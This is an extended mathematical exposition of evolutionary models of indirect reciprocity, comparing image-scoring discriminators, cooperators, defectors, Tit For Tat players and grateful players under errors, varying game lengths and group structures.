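Cooperators and defectors, who never check reputations, together make up a share 1 − z of the population. Above the horizontal line at 1/3, discriminators increase if cooperators make up less than a fraction p of these players, and decrease if cooperators make up more. The second rule is unchanged, so cooperators gain on defectors if discriminators make up more than 1/2 of the population.

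Under these rules, the population cycles. If it starts with many discriminators and many defectors, cooperators increase relative to defectors. Once cooperators exceed the fraction p, discriminators begin to decline, because refusing strangers is now a poor policy. When discriminators fall below one half, defectors increase relative to cooperators. Cooperators soon fall below p, discriminators recover, and the cycle repeats. Each path above the line is a closed loop.

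The loops surround a rest point at which all three types are present:

x = p(1 − 2c/b), y = (1 − p)(1 − 2c/b), z = 2c/b.

With b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.9, the rest point is 45% cooperators, 5% defectors and 50% discriminators. Small loops around it take about 30 units of time. On larger loops the shares vary more, but their averages over a full cycle equal their values at the rest point.

The rest point is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a disturbed population moves to a different loop instead of returning to the point. Nowak and Sigmund point out that this cycling cannot last forever, because a run of random shocks can carry the population to wider and wider loops and eventually past the line at 1/3, beyond which defectors take over.

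### Why trust in strangers spreads

The prejudice p is a trait like any other, so selection can act on it. Suppose that there are two kinds of discriminator, one helping strangers with probability p and the other with probability ρ, and let z be their combined share. Help in round 1 costs c. It makes the helper good in round 2, when his donor is a discriminator with probability z, and so earns him bz on average. From round 3 on, if there is one, the two kinds fare alike, because in round 2 both know the labels and act on them in the same way. Their payoffs therefore differ by

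(p − ρ)(bz − c),

and the ratio of the first kind to the second grows at exactly this rate.

The more trusting kind wins if z is above c/b. This is true wherever discriminators can hold out against defectors, because that requires z to be above c/(b − c), which is higher. If z is below c/b, the more suspicious kind does better, but defectors are taking over there anyway.

We can also calculate how fast trust spreads while the population moves around its loops. The average of z over a loop is 2c/b, so bz − c averages c. For c = 1, a mutant with p = 1 among discriminators with p = 0.9 therefore gains on them at an average rate of 0.1, and takes about 46 units of time to grow from 1% to half of all discriminators.

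Each more trusting mutant replaces its predecessor, and p climbs towards 1. As it does so, the rest point moves left until it reaches the edge without defectors, and the loops lengthen and finally open into the arcs of the failed invasions. Selection for trust thus removes the difference between discriminators and cooperators in a population without defectors, and with it the only force that kept the two types at a definite ratio. (Mistakes bring a difference back, because they too give some discriminators a bad label.)

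### A random number of rounds

The failed invasions depend on an assumption that looks harmless, the fixed number of rounds. Let another round follow each one with probability w instead, and return to discriminators who trust all strangers. An act of help now has the same value whenever it takes place, wbz − c, as in the contest without cooperators. A player's lead over a defector is this value multiplied by the number of times he helps. A cooperator helps 1/(1 − w) times on average. A discriminator helps

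(1 − w + wx)/[(1 − w)(1 − wz)]

times, which is less than that if there are any defectors. Hence

Px = (wbz − c)/(1 − w), Pz = Px(1 − w + wx)/(1 − wz).

If z equals c/(wb), the net payoff from helping is zero, and all three types earn the same whatever the proportions of cooperators and defectors. The horizontal path is now a line of rest points from one side of the triangle to the other. Below the line, defectors earn more than both kinds of helper and take over. Above it, they earn less than both and decline from the start.

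This leaves no zone in between. If players live for N rounds on average, w is (N − 1)/N, and the line lies at Nc/[(N − 1)b]. With N fixed rounds, this was the upper boundary, above which defectors decline at once. So defectors now win throughout the zone where invasions failed with fixed rounds.

The pattern is the same when donors know only some recipients' labels. The line of rest points lies at the threshold found earlier for that case, and a mixture of helpers is safe from defectors as long as its share of discriminators is above that threshold. Drift can still move the mixture freely along the edge, so this safety is also temporary.

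Repeated invasions also have the opposite effect when the number of rounds is random. Above the line, a discriminator again loses more than it saves by each refusal, so cooperators gain on discriminators while the defectors last. If defectors replace a tenth of each type in a population with four cooperators to every five discriminators (56% discriminators), they die out in both games when b = 4 and c = 1. They leave 64% discriminators in the two-round game, but only 52% in the random-length game with w = 0.75. If such invasions recur in the random-length game, the first seven fail and the eighth succeeds, even without drift. Smaller invasions each reduce the discriminators' share by less. Nowak and Sigmund's conclusion that defectors must invade rarely to succeed therefore holds for lives of two rounds but not for lives of random length.

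The outcome depends on whether refusing to help a defector harms the player who refuses. In *Partial Compliance*, Jiborn (2007) argued that a small but steady supply of defectors stabilises Tit For Tat in games between the same two partners. If a few players are always experimenting with defection, unconditional cooperators do strictly worse than Tit For Tat players and can no longer spread by drift. He concluded that a community should punish defectors without trying too hard to prevent anyone from experimenting. A Tit For Tat player who refuses a defector loses nothing, since that partner would never have helped him anyway. Under image scoring, the refusal damages his reputation with everyone else. When Jiborn turned to reputations, he chose a rule that lets players refuse the guilty without becoming guilty themselves, and remarked that image scoring would have somewhat different implications.

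Jiborn left the balance between selection and experimentation to computer simulations. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated such a case with 100 players. Each player either always helped, never helped, or returned a partner's help but forgave one refusal in ten. The cost of help was 70% of the benefit. When players switched to a random strategy in 2.5 to 6% of their revisions, they cooperated about 90% of the time. When they did so in 0.4% or fewer, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

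Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons why frequent mutation helps reciprocators. It keeps a few defectors in the population, so reciprocators get higher payoffs than unconditional cooperators and drift cannot replace them. It also keeps introducing reciprocators into populations of defectors, until there are enough of them for cooperation to give the higher payoff. The second reason should also apply to reputation checkers, since they have a threshold to cross. The first applies only where a player loses less by refusing a defector than by helping him.

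## Do reputation checkers survive when people make mistakes?

So far, we have assumed that every attempt to help succeeds. In real life people forget, misunderstand or lack the means, and under image scoring a player who fails to help gets a bad reputation whatever the reason. Theorists call such a failure an implementation error and assume it happens with probability ε each time a player tries to help. They usually assume that refusals never fail, since refusing only means doing nothing. In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, Brandt and Sigmund report that the dynamics hardly change if refusals can fail too.

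Their model also lets players enter a large population one by one, instead of all starting together. Players interact with different partners at random times and then leave. The mix of types changes so slowly that it stays practically constant during one player's life. Each player is again a donor once and a recipient once per round, another round follows with probability w, and a donor knows the recipient's label with probability q.

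### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a cooperator fails to help someone by mistake and gets a bad reputation. A discriminator who knows this refuses to help him, and so gets a bad reputation too. Another discriminator then refuses to help the first one, and so on. One mistake can spread through the population this way, whereas between two fixed partners it would affect only those two.

To see how far it travels, let h be the share of players who are good. A player is good if he tried to help on his last turn as donor and succeeded. Cooperators always try. Discriminators try if they don't know the recipient's label, which has probability 1 − q, or if they know it and it is good, which has probability qh. Therefore

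h = (1 − ε)[x + z(1 − q + qh)],

and solving for h gives

h = (1 − ε)[x + (1 − q)z] / [1 − (1 − ε)qz].

Suppose players fail in 5% of their attempts to help (ε = 0.05) and discriminators know a recipient's label 80% of the time (q = 0.8). Then 95% of players are good in a population of cooperators, but only 79% are in a population of discriminators. If discriminators knew every label, the share of good players, h, would fall to zero and nobody would help. Not knowing some labels limits the damage, because a discriminator who doesn't know that a recipient is bad helps him and stays good.

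### Why defectors do as well as the helpers

When everyone knew every label and nobody made mistakes, an act of help was worth wbz − c to the helper. Now an attempt succeeds, and costs c, only with probability 1 − ε, and the good label it earns pays off only if the next donor is a discriminator who knows it and whose own help succeeds. The expected value of an attempt is therefore

(1 − ε)[wbq(1 − ε)z − c].

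A cooperator makes one attempt per round, a defector none, and a discriminator 1 − q + qh on average. The last number is the same in every round of a discriminator's life, because the population around him stays the same. Over a lifetime of 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, this gives

Px − Py = (1 − ε)[wbq(1 − ε)z − c]/(1 − w)

Pz − Py = (Px − Py)(1 − q + qh).

With mistakes, some players are always bad, so the factor 1 − q + qh is below 1. Cooperators and discriminators can then earn the same only if their payoff differences from defectors are both zero. So no mixture of cooperators and discriminators can be in balance and also earn more than defectors.

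In *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund list changes to the model under which this result still holds. The types can make mistakes at different rates, and discriminators can distrust strangers instead of trusting them. Discriminators can also help whenever their own reputation is bad, to repair it. The distribution of the number of rounds does not matter either, as long as players enter one by one.

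### A population on the brink

All three types earn the same wherever

z = c/[wbq(1 − ε)],

which is a horizontal line of rest points across the triangle. For b = 4, c = 1, w = 0.9, q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the line lies at a height of 0.37. Without mistakes it would lie at 0.35, so they barely raise it. If q were below 0.29, the line would lie above the top corner of the triangle, and defectors would win from every mixed start.

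Mistakes do change where populations above the line end up. Without mistakes, such a population loses its defectors and stops somewhere on the left-hand edge, often with more discriminators than it needs to resist defectors. With mistakes, there are always some bad players to refuse. Above the line, a discriminator loses more from each refusal than it saves, so cooperators keep gaining on discriminators, even when hardly any defectors are left. This stops only at the line, where the loss equals the saving. Selection therefore brings the population down to the lowest share of discriminators that can still resist defectors.

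In a population that starts with 40% cooperators, 10% defectors and 50% discriminators, a cooperator's lifetime payoff is 3.5 higher than a defector's, and a discriminator's is 2.8 higher than a defector's. The population ends with 63% cooperators, 37% discriminators and a few defectors per million.

The two papers by Brandt and Sigmund disagree about where exactly such paths end. According to the appendix of the paper on moral hazard, they all end at the left end of the line, where there are no defectors. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, they end at various points along the line. The second account must be right, because Brandt and Sigmund also find that the quantity

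z/[x^(1 − q) · y^(εq)]

stays constant along every path. If the defectors' share y fell to zero while x and z did not, this quantity would grow without limit.

The same quantity shows which parts of the line are safe. On each path, the discriminators' share peaks where the ratio of defectors to cooperators is εq/(1 − q), here 0.2. On the line, that is about 11% defectors. With fewer defectors than that, a slightly disturbed population returns to the line. With more, any small loss of discriminators sends the population to the defectors' corner.

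But the population may return to a different point on the line. Suppose it starts at the left end, and new defectors replace 2% of each type. The discriminators are now just below the line, so helping doesn't pay and defectors do best. Cooperators lose most because they help most, so the discriminators' share climbs back to the line. By then defectors make up 4% of the population, and they remain because all three types earn the same. After a second influx of 2%, the discriminators' share peaks at 36.0%, just short of the line at 36.5%, and defectors take over. A single influx of 3% would also have let them take over.

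A shock may happen to move the population back to the left, but selection never does, because it doesn't act along the line. Given enough time, shocks therefore carry the population to where defectors win, and nothing in the model brings it back.

### The dispute over image scoring

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised the first doubts about image scoring in 2001. They questioned whether a type that refuses to help defectors could evolve, since refusing damages its own reputation. They suggested that people instead judge by Sugden's rule, which excuses a refusal to help someone bad.

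In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make mistakes, even in a population that mixes discriminators with cooperators. Such a mixture would support cooperation as well as discriminators alone if it were stable. They assumed that all players start together and that another round follows each one with probability w. Selection then leads to a definite ratio of cooperators to discriminators, but defectors earn just as much at that ratio and can spread after a random loss of discriminators.

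Fishman replied in 2003 with a model in which helpers sometimes lack the resources to help, which has the same effect as a mistake. When all players live for the same fixed number of rounds, as they do in his model, the mixture of cooperators and discriminators repels defectors and recovers from small disturbances.

Brandt and Sigmund thought both assumptions about the number of rounds were unrealistic. Players in an experiment may all start together, but people outside the laboratory join and leave a community at different times. They therefore modelled players entering one by one, and the results support Panchanathan and Boyd. But they also answered the critics by pointing out that people in experiments pay to punish others, so the cost of refusing may not deter them, and that the excusing rules require a lot of knowledge about who did what to whom.

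### Why the number of rounds matters

Whether cooperation survives depends on how players' lives end. As in the two-round game, a player loses nothing by refusing to help in the last round, whereas an earlier refusal may lose the player more than it saves. Discriminators therefore do better if their refusals come late in life.

When players start together, discriminators refuse more often as the game goes on. They refuse nobody in round 1, but then mistakes produce bad labels, and refusing to help players with bad labels produces more of them. If everyone lives for exactly ten rounds, with b, c, q and ε as before, and there are no defectors, cooperators and discriminators earn the same when discriminators make up 37.2% of the population. At that share, discriminators refuse 4.7% of recipients on average in the first nine rounds and 5.6% in the last.

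Let a be the net gain from an attempt to help in any of the first nine rounds, leaving out the factor 1 − ε. Cooperators gain a nine times and lose c = 1 once, so they earn the same as defectors when a = 1/9. If discriminators' refusals were spread evenly over the ten rounds, they would also earn the same as cooperators at this value. But discriminators refuse most in the last round, when refusing has no later consequences, so they and cooperators earn the same only at a higher a, about 0.13. At that value, both earn more than defectors.

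The lead is slight, 0.17 in a lifetime payoff of about 28, but it is enough to make defectors decline. With a constant probability w of another round, there is no lead, because an attempt to help then has the same value at every age and the timing of refusals doesn't matter. The lead also disappears when players enter one by one, even if everyone lives for exactly ten rounds, because newcomers meet people who already have labels and so refuse as often in their first round as in their last.

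Brandt and Sigmund note that a stable mixture also exists if players start together and the number of rounds follows a Poisson distribution. This fits the same explanation, because under that distribution another round becomes less likely as a player completes more rounds.

### Acquaintance that grows with age

Most of us learn more about our neighbours the longer we live among them. Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui built this into a model in which a recipient of help also gains the donor's acquaintances. Brandt and Sigmund assumed only that in round n of his life a player knows a recipient's label with probability qₙ, which rises with n.

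Discriminators can then refuse few people when young and more when old, so their refusals come late even though players enter one by one. Let q be the average of qₙ over all rounds that people play. Let s be the average over the same rounds of what the player knew one round earlier, with zero for the first round. Cooperators and discriminators earn the same at

z = c/[b(1 − ε)s],

provided that c is less than b(1 − ε)s. Brandt and Sigmund show that cooperators do better than defectors at this point if first rounds make up a small enough share of all rounds. The population then has two stable end states, one with defectors only and one with both helping types.

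For example, suppose everyone lives for ten rounds and qₙ rises in equal steps from 0.62 to 0.98, averaging 0.8. Cooperators and discriminators then earn the same when discriminators make up 37.5%, and at that point both earn 0.24 more than defectors over a lifetime.

This repair also depends on how people's time in the community ends. If another round always follows with probability w, then s equals wq, and the formula gives the same line of rest points as before. No share of first rounds is small enough to prevent this, because the share and the ratio of s to q change together. As before, the timing of refusals matters only if a good label loses value with age. Growing acquaintance therefore saves cooperation if people have some idea of when they will leave the community, but not if their chance of staying never changes.

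Brandt and Sigmund add that the opposite assumptions also work, with acquaintance shrinking with age and discriminators refusing to help people they don't know. In both versions, people become less generous as they grow older.

### Judging people on more than one action

Under the rule used so far, one failure is enough to make a player bad. Ulrich Berger proposed a more tolerant discriminator in 2011, in a model with three possible scores. *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information* (Berger and Grüne, 2016) extended the idea to any number of observed actions. Before each decision, a donor sees a random sample of n of the recipient's past actions and helps if no more than a certain number of them are refusals. He doesn't need to know whom the recipient refused or why.

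Let p be the share of occasions on which players have helped in the past. If donors see one action and demand that it was help, they help with probability (1 − ε)p. This is always less than p, so each mistake lowers the standard for everyone and helping dies out. Now let donors see two actions and refuse only if both were refusals. They then help with probability

(1 − ε)[1 − (1 − p)²],

and p settles at (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05 this is 94.7%, compared with 95% for a cooperator. A mistake no longer spreads easily, since it takes two refusals in the sample to provoke another.

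This tolerance also keeps out cooperators. A cooperator among these discriminators helps 0.26 percentage points more often than they do, but since they hardly ever refuse anyone, he receives help only about 0.03 points more often. The extra help he gives isn't worth its cost unless b is more than ten times c. A stricter player who helps only if both observed actions were help does so 85% of the time. He saves some costs, but others help him less often, and he loses overall if b is more than about 5.3 times c. The tolerant type is therefore evolutionarily stable among all players who use such thresholds, including cooperators and defectors, if

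ε(2 − ε) < c/b < 4ε(1 − ε).

If donors see only one action, no such range exists. The help a player receives then rises in direct proportion to the help he gives, so extra help brings the same return however much he already gives. With two or more observations, the return on extra help falls as he gives more, so the best amount to give can be the amount the discriminators already give.

For b = 4 and c = 1, the condition requires an error rate between 6.7% and 13.4%. At the 5% used above, mistakes are too rare and stricter players can invade. Errors can protect cooperation here because both limits on c/b shrink to zero as ε does. If donors see three actions, Berger and Grüne's formulas give a mixture at ε = 0.05 of players who forgive one refusal in three and players who forgive two. This mixture is stable for c/b between about 0.01 and 0.30, which includes our value of 0.25.

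Berger and Grüne acknowledge that their result shows a population of tolerant discriminators can defend itself, but not how large a share of them is needed to reach that state. The result also depends on which strategies players can use. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin showed in 2015 that defection is the only stable outcome if players see only past actions and can use any strategy. A player who ignores reputations and helps at random 94.7% of the time earns exactly as much as the tolerant discriminators. Such players can spread by drift until there are too few discriminators left to stop defectors. The same objection applies to any rule that looks only at past actions. How serious it is depends on whether real people would adopt such a peculiar habit.

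### Games with three players

In *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, Suzuki and Akiyama divided the population at random into groups of three in every round. Each player can pay c to give b/2 to each of the other two. A discriminator pays only if both partners have good reputations. All players start together, another round follows with probability 0.95, and 1% of attempts to help fail. The outcome depends on the cost of helping relative to the benefit.

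| c/b | Possible end states |
|---|---|
| below about 0.05 | cooperators with discriminators, or defectors only |
| 0.05 to 0.4 | cooperators with discriminators, discriminators only, or defectors only |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | discriminators only, or defectors only |
| above 0.8 | defectors only |

Discriminators can persist as the only strategy in this game because cooperators have trouble invading them. A lone cooperator keeps his good label, but he usually shares a group with two discriminators. If one of them has a bad label, the other refuses to help, and the cooperator suffers too. However, in a population of only discriminators, bad labels spread until hardly anyone helps.

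The mixture with cooperators is more useful, because most players in it help. It also recovers from disturbances. If some discriminators disappear by chance, defectors increase for a while and then decline, and the original mixture returns. Suzuki and Akiyama call cooperators the nucleus, whose steady help keeps labels good, and discriminators the shield against defectors. Bjørn Lomborg had used both terms earlier for games between fixed partners.

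Their payoff formulas suggest why a third player makes such a difference. A good label now brings help from a discriminator only if the other partner is also good, so it is worth less when many players are bad. Everyone starts out good, and bad labels accumulate over the rounds. Discriminators therefore refuse to help most often when a good label is worth least, the same advantage they have in Fishman's game.

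The result therefore depends on players starting together. If they entered one by one, with the same probability w of another round at every age, the share of good players would be the same throughout a player's life. Every attempt to help would then be worth the same, and defectors would again do as well as the helpers wherever the helping strategies earned equal payoffs. So groups of three sustain image scoring when all players start together, but not obviously when they join at different times, as people do in a village.

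### Meeting and watching some types more than others

All these models assume that players meet at random. *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation* (Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2018) changes this assumption and also models how discriminators get their information. In each round, discriminators observe a fraction of the population, and before the next round they forget each label they know with some probability. They help half of the players they know nothing about. The model has no implementation errors, but ignorance has a similar effect, because discriminators sometimes refuse to help a cooperator and get a bad label for it.

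Everyone plays ten rounds, with b = 10 and c = 1. If players meet and observe one another at random, the population circles around a mixture of all three types, and a large enough shock lets defectors take over. If players instead meet their own type less often than they would by chance, by a factor of 0.93, and discriminators also observe one another less often by the same factor, cooperators and discriminators form a stable mixture without defectors. The change is small, since in a population with 40% discriminators, a discriminator would meet another one 38% of the time. With a factor of 0.98, all three types coexist stably.

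Discriminators benefit from meeting other types because cooperators are the best partners. The more often discriminators meet cooperators, the larger the discriminators' share of the mixture, until it is large enough to keep defectors out. Watching fellow discriminators more than others has the same effect, since discriminators then know one another's good labels and help one another more. The longer the game, the smaller the bias needed in whom discriminators meet or watch, and with unlimited rounds no bias is needed.

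As described earlier, a little clustering helps a few discriminators spread among defectors. Once discriminators are common and live among cooperators, however, cooperators displace them, and clustering makes this worse by keeping discriminators away from the people who always help. In Brush and colleagues' model, strong clustering instead produces a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, because cooperators then help mostly each other.

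More information isn't always better either. With the factor at 0.93 and discriminators observing 30% of the population per round, Brush and colleagues varied the probability that discriminators remember a label from one round to the next. At 0.25, defectors always win. At 0.6, cooperators and discriminators form a stable mixture without defectors. At 1, defectors return and coexist with the other two types. With better memory, more discriminators know the cooperators' good labels, so cooperators earn more and displace discriminators, and defectors can then exploit the cooperators. Observing more people has the same effect at first, but beyond a certain point discriminators recognise defectors often enough to drive them out again.

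## How do reputation checkers compare with players who remember only their own partners?

Discriminators depend on news about strangers, but players who meet the same partner repeatedly can rely on their own memory. The discriminator's counterpart in this setting is the Tit For Tat player, who helps a new partner once and then copies that partner's last move. Brandt and Sigmund studied this type alongside cooperators and defectors using the same replicator equation, so we can compare the two games formula by formula.

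### Tit For Tat in the replicator equation

Each player now has one partner, drawn at random, for the whole game. In every round both partners decide at the same time whether to help, and another round follows with probability w. Let z be the share of Tit For Tat players, and suppose that nobody makes mistakes. A defector then gets help from a Tit For Tat partner only in round 1, whereas a cooperator gets it in every round. Averaged over all rounds and measured relative to defectors, the payoffs are

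Px = −c + wbz, Py = 0, Pz = −c + wbz + wcy.

The term wbz is the help that defectors miss after round 1, and wcy is the cost that Tit For Tat players save by refusing defectors after round 1.

If w is 1/2, games last two rounds on average. Doubling the payoffs changes only the speed of the dynamics and gives bz − 2c for cooperators and bz − 2c + cy for Tit For Tat players. These are the payoffs of the two-round reputation game, so the paths through the triangle are the same, including the failed invasions. In both games, a player loses nothing by refusing a defector.

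In longer games the two kinds of memory have very different effects. The equation for Tit For Tat players is

dz/dt = yz[w(b − c)z − c(1 − w)],

so they increase if z is above (1 − w)c/[w(b − c)]. The table compares this with the threshold c/(wb) for discriminators who know every label, with b = 4 and c = 1.

| Average number of rounds | Tit For Tat must exceed | Discriminators must exceed |
|---|---|---|
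| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 25% |

A Tit For Tat player loses c only once to each defector, while its gain from another Tit For Tat player grows with every round. If the game is long enough, a few Tit For Tat players can invade a population of defectors. Discriminators cannot, because each time they refuse to help they get a bad label, and they eventually stop helping each other.

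Longer games also protect mixtures of Tit For Tat players and cooperators. Defectors earn more than both if z is below c/(wb), but they take over only if z is below the Tit For Tat threshold. With ten rounds on average, their invasions fail even if only 4% of the population plays Tit For Tat. In the reputation game with a fixed number of rounds, more rounds closed the range of z in which invasions fail.

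### Mistakes between partners

Now let each attempt to help fail with probability ε. If one of two Tit For Tat players fails to help, the other refuses in the next round, and they take turns refusing until another attempt to help fails. After that, neither ever helps again. With w = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, two Tit For Tat players help each other in 66% of rounds on average, while two cooperators do so in 95%.

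Feuds like these give cooperators an advantage over Tit For Tat players when defectors are rare. As a result, the three types earn the same at a single point inside the triangle, where

z = c/[wb(1 − ε)] and y/x = wε/(1 − w).

For b = 4 and c = 1, the rest point is 49% cooperators, 22% defectors and 29% Tit For Tat players. Reputation checkers have the same 29% share along the line of rest points in the reputation game when everyone knows every label. In that game the population settles on the line, but here it circles the rest point. When Tit For Tat players are common, cooperators gain on defectors. As defectors become rare, the feuds matter more and Tit For Tat players decline. Once Tit For Tat players fall below 29%, defectors gain on cooperators, and Tit For Tat players recover because they again have many defectors to refuse.

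As with discriminators who distrust strangers, the paths form closed loops, and the average shares over each loop equal the shares at the rest point. There are fewer defectors when mistakes are rarer, about 6% on average if ε is 0.01. The loops fill the part of the triangle above a horizontal path, which is at a height of 5.7% for ε = 0.05. Below that path, defectors take over. Random shocks can also carry the population from loop to loop here until defectors win, so Brandt and Sigmund conclude that cooperation is only temporary in both games.

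The games differ in who returns the help. In the reputation game, the return comes from a stranger who knows only that the donor helped. An attempt to help is therefore worth the same whoever the recipient was, so the three types tie all along a line. With fixed partners, the return comes from the recipient, so help is wasted on a defector but not on a Tit For Tat player. Tit For Tat players gain by refusing defectors but lose by refusing one another after a mistake, so whether they do better than cooperators depends on how many defectors and other Tit For Tat players they meet. For all three types to tie, these gains and losses must balance, and the return from helping must also make up for what the donor gives up. Only one point satisfies both conditions.

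### Rare mistakes and endless games

Theorists often simplify a model by assuming that there are no mistakes or that the game never ends. For Tit For Tat, the result depends on which assumption they make first. The average number of times that a Tit For Tat player helps another per round is

(1 − w)(1 − ε)/(1 − w + wε).

| Average number of rounds | Mistakes in 5% of attempts | In 1% | In 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
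| 10 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

If mistakes disappear first, the value is 1 however long the game lasts, and Tit For Tat players earn as much as cooperators in any mixture of the two. If the game becomes endless first, the value is 0 however rare mistakes are, because every pair eventually makes two of them, and Tit For Tat players earn as much as defectors in any mixture of the two. The result depends on the number of mistakes per game, which neither assumption alone determines.

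These results assume that refusals never fail. If an intended refusal sometimes turns into help, a feud can end by accident. If this happens as often as intended help fails, two Tit For Tat players in an endless game help each other half the time. In the reputation game, it matters little whether refusals can fail or the game is endless, because a player's bad label can always improve when they meet someone good or unknown, whereas a feud depends only on how the two partners treat each other.

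### Few partners met often, or many met rarely

In 2021 Laura Schmid and three colleagues put both kinds of memory into one model. Two players at a time, drawn at random from a group of n, decide whether to help each other while everyone else watches. Each player keeps a private opinion of every other player. He always updates it after his own encounters with that player. After that player's encounters with others, he updates it with a probability that is part of his strategy. A player whose probability is 0 relies only on direct experience, like a Tit For Tat player, while one whose probability is 1 counts every encounter, as in image scoring. Onlookers misread an encounter with probability e, but the two players involved never do.

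Let s be the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, restate the conditions under which full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium:

direct experience: s > c/b

reputation: s > c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2e)b − c)].

With b = 4, c = 1 and 50 players, direct experience supports cooperation only if s, the chance of meeting the same partner again, is above 25%. Reputation requires an s of only 0.8% if onlookers misread 5% of what they see, and 3% if they misread 30%. The two requirements are equal when onlookers misread 37.5%, and above about 38% reputation cannot support cooperation. If onlookers never err, both conditions require the chance of another encounter to exceed c/b, but direct experience requires that encounter to be with the same partner, while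 for reputation it can be with anybody.

Reputation therefore supports cooperation better in a large group whose members rarely meet the same person twice, as long as news is fairly reliable. Direct experience works better when people have few partners and meet them often, or when they can't trust what they hear.

The strategies behind these equilibria sometimes forgive a refusal to help. If a player's partner relies on direct experience and forgives with probability f, refusing saves the player c now but lowers his expected payoff at the next encounter by sb(1 − f). These amounts are equal when f = 1 − c/(sb), or 72% for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 0.9, and the player then earns the same whatever he does. With a suitable f, the same calculation works for reputation and removes an old objection to image scoring, since refusing a defector no longer leaves the discriminator worse off. But Hübner and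 colleagues point out that someone who deviates isn't worse off either, so these equilibria are not evolutionarily stable and other strategies can spread by drift.

Hübner and colleagues also studied other two-player conflicts between private and common interest, where the value of helping depends on whether the other player helps too. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium with direct experience, reputation or any mixture of them, if mistakes are rare enough and players meet often enough. But with reputation, once there are mistakes and more than two players in the population, rules based only on a person's last action no longer work. Players must also consider what that person's partner did in the same encounter. The simpler rules are enough in the special case of the donation game, because one player's help adds the same amount whatever the other does.

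### What spreads when both are available

A population may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, simulated groups of 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1. Players tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally try a random strategy. When everyone must use the same kind of information, cooperation evolves only with reputation if pairs meet again with probability 0.5, but direct experience produces more cooperation than reputation if that probability is 0.99. The thresholds derived above may explain this difference. A few Tit For Tat players can spread among defectors if the game is long, whereas reputation checkers need to be a sizeable share of the population however long it is.

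Players who can choose between the two kinds of information rely mostly on reputation unless onlookers make many errors. In one case with very long games (s = 0.999) and almost no errors, though, they cooperate mostly through direct experience. Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in a third kind of player, who makes the results much less favourable to cooperation.

### Helping because someone helped you

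Tit For Tat can be adapted to interactions between strangers in two ways. A player can copy what the recipient last did to someone else, as discriminators do, or what someone else last did to him. A player who does the latter helps out of gratitude, or "pays it forward". *The Social Contagion of Generosity* describes this motive as backward-looking, a response to help already received, whereas people who help for the sake of their reputation are thinking of help they may receive later.

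Grateful players always lose to defectors in Brandt and Sigmund's model. Let h now be the share of players who received help in the previous round. Relative to defectors, the payoffs per round are

Px = −c(1 − ε), Pz = −c(1 − ε)[1 − w(1 − h)].

Both are negative for every mix of types, and neither contains the benefit b. Nobody looks at what a player has done, so helping has no effect on the help he receives, and grateful players do better than cooperators only because they help less. More rounds or fewer mistakes don't change this.

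Animals and people do sometimes help a stranger after someone else has helped them. Rutte and Taborsky (2007), in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, trained female rats to pull a stick that produced food for a partner. Rats that had received help from others pulled more often for an unknown partner than rats that had not. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, found similar behavior among people in a large laboratory game, although the title indicates that it did not last. In *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, 40 students could give 20 yen to a fixed partner, who received 40, and 40 others played a pay-it-forward version. Earlier help and refusals influenced later decisions more among the students with fixed partners. People also pass on bad treatment, as the title of *Individuals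 reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* suggests.

Gratitude can support cooperation better in a small group than in Brandt and Sigmund's very large population, because a chain of help or refusals may come back to the person who started it. Pal and colleagues show that full cooperation among grateful players is an equilibrium if s is above c/b, the same condition as for direct experience. But with 50 players, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 0.9, this cooperation is fragile because grateful players can forgive at most 6% of refusals, compared with 72% for players who rely on direct experience.

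In their simulations with s = 0.999 and errors in 0.1% of observations, players used direct experience 38% of the time, reputation 32% and gratitude 30%, and those using gratitude rarely cooperated. Everyone helps in a cooperative population, so grateful players earn as much as the others and can replace them by drift. Defectors then invade easily, and cooperation seldom returns. But it survives if players try random strategies in about one revision in ten, because direct experience then prevails. At much higher or lower rates, players help only about half the time. Tkadlec and colleagues found a similar benefit of experimentation when players could choose only direct reciprocity or unconditional strategies.

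### Gratitude combined with reputation

Reputation might supply what gratitude lacks. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity*, studied a type who helps anyone after receiving help and otherwise helps only good recipients. They changed the assessment rule so that a donor's label depends only on what he does after receiving help. After a round without help, he can refuse anyone and keep his label. If there are no mistakes and b is more than 2c, every mix of this type with cooperators and defectors ends with a share

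z = (b − 2c)/(b − c)

of the combined type and the rest defectors. For b = 4 and c = 1 these shares are two thirds and one third, and players help in 59% of their turns. When the combined type is common, its members usually receive help and so help defectors too, which lets defectors persist. When it is rare, they usually receive none and become selective. Under ordinary image scoring the same mixture exists, but cooperators can enter it and prepare the way for defectors.

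*Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) extends the idea to groups of N players in which each contribution benefits the others. If there is no extra cost to being a reciprocator, its payoff formula gives a balance at

(1 − z)^(N − 1) = c/(b − c).

For N = 2 this is Sasaki and colleagues' result. In groups of five, the combined type's share falls from 67% to 24%.

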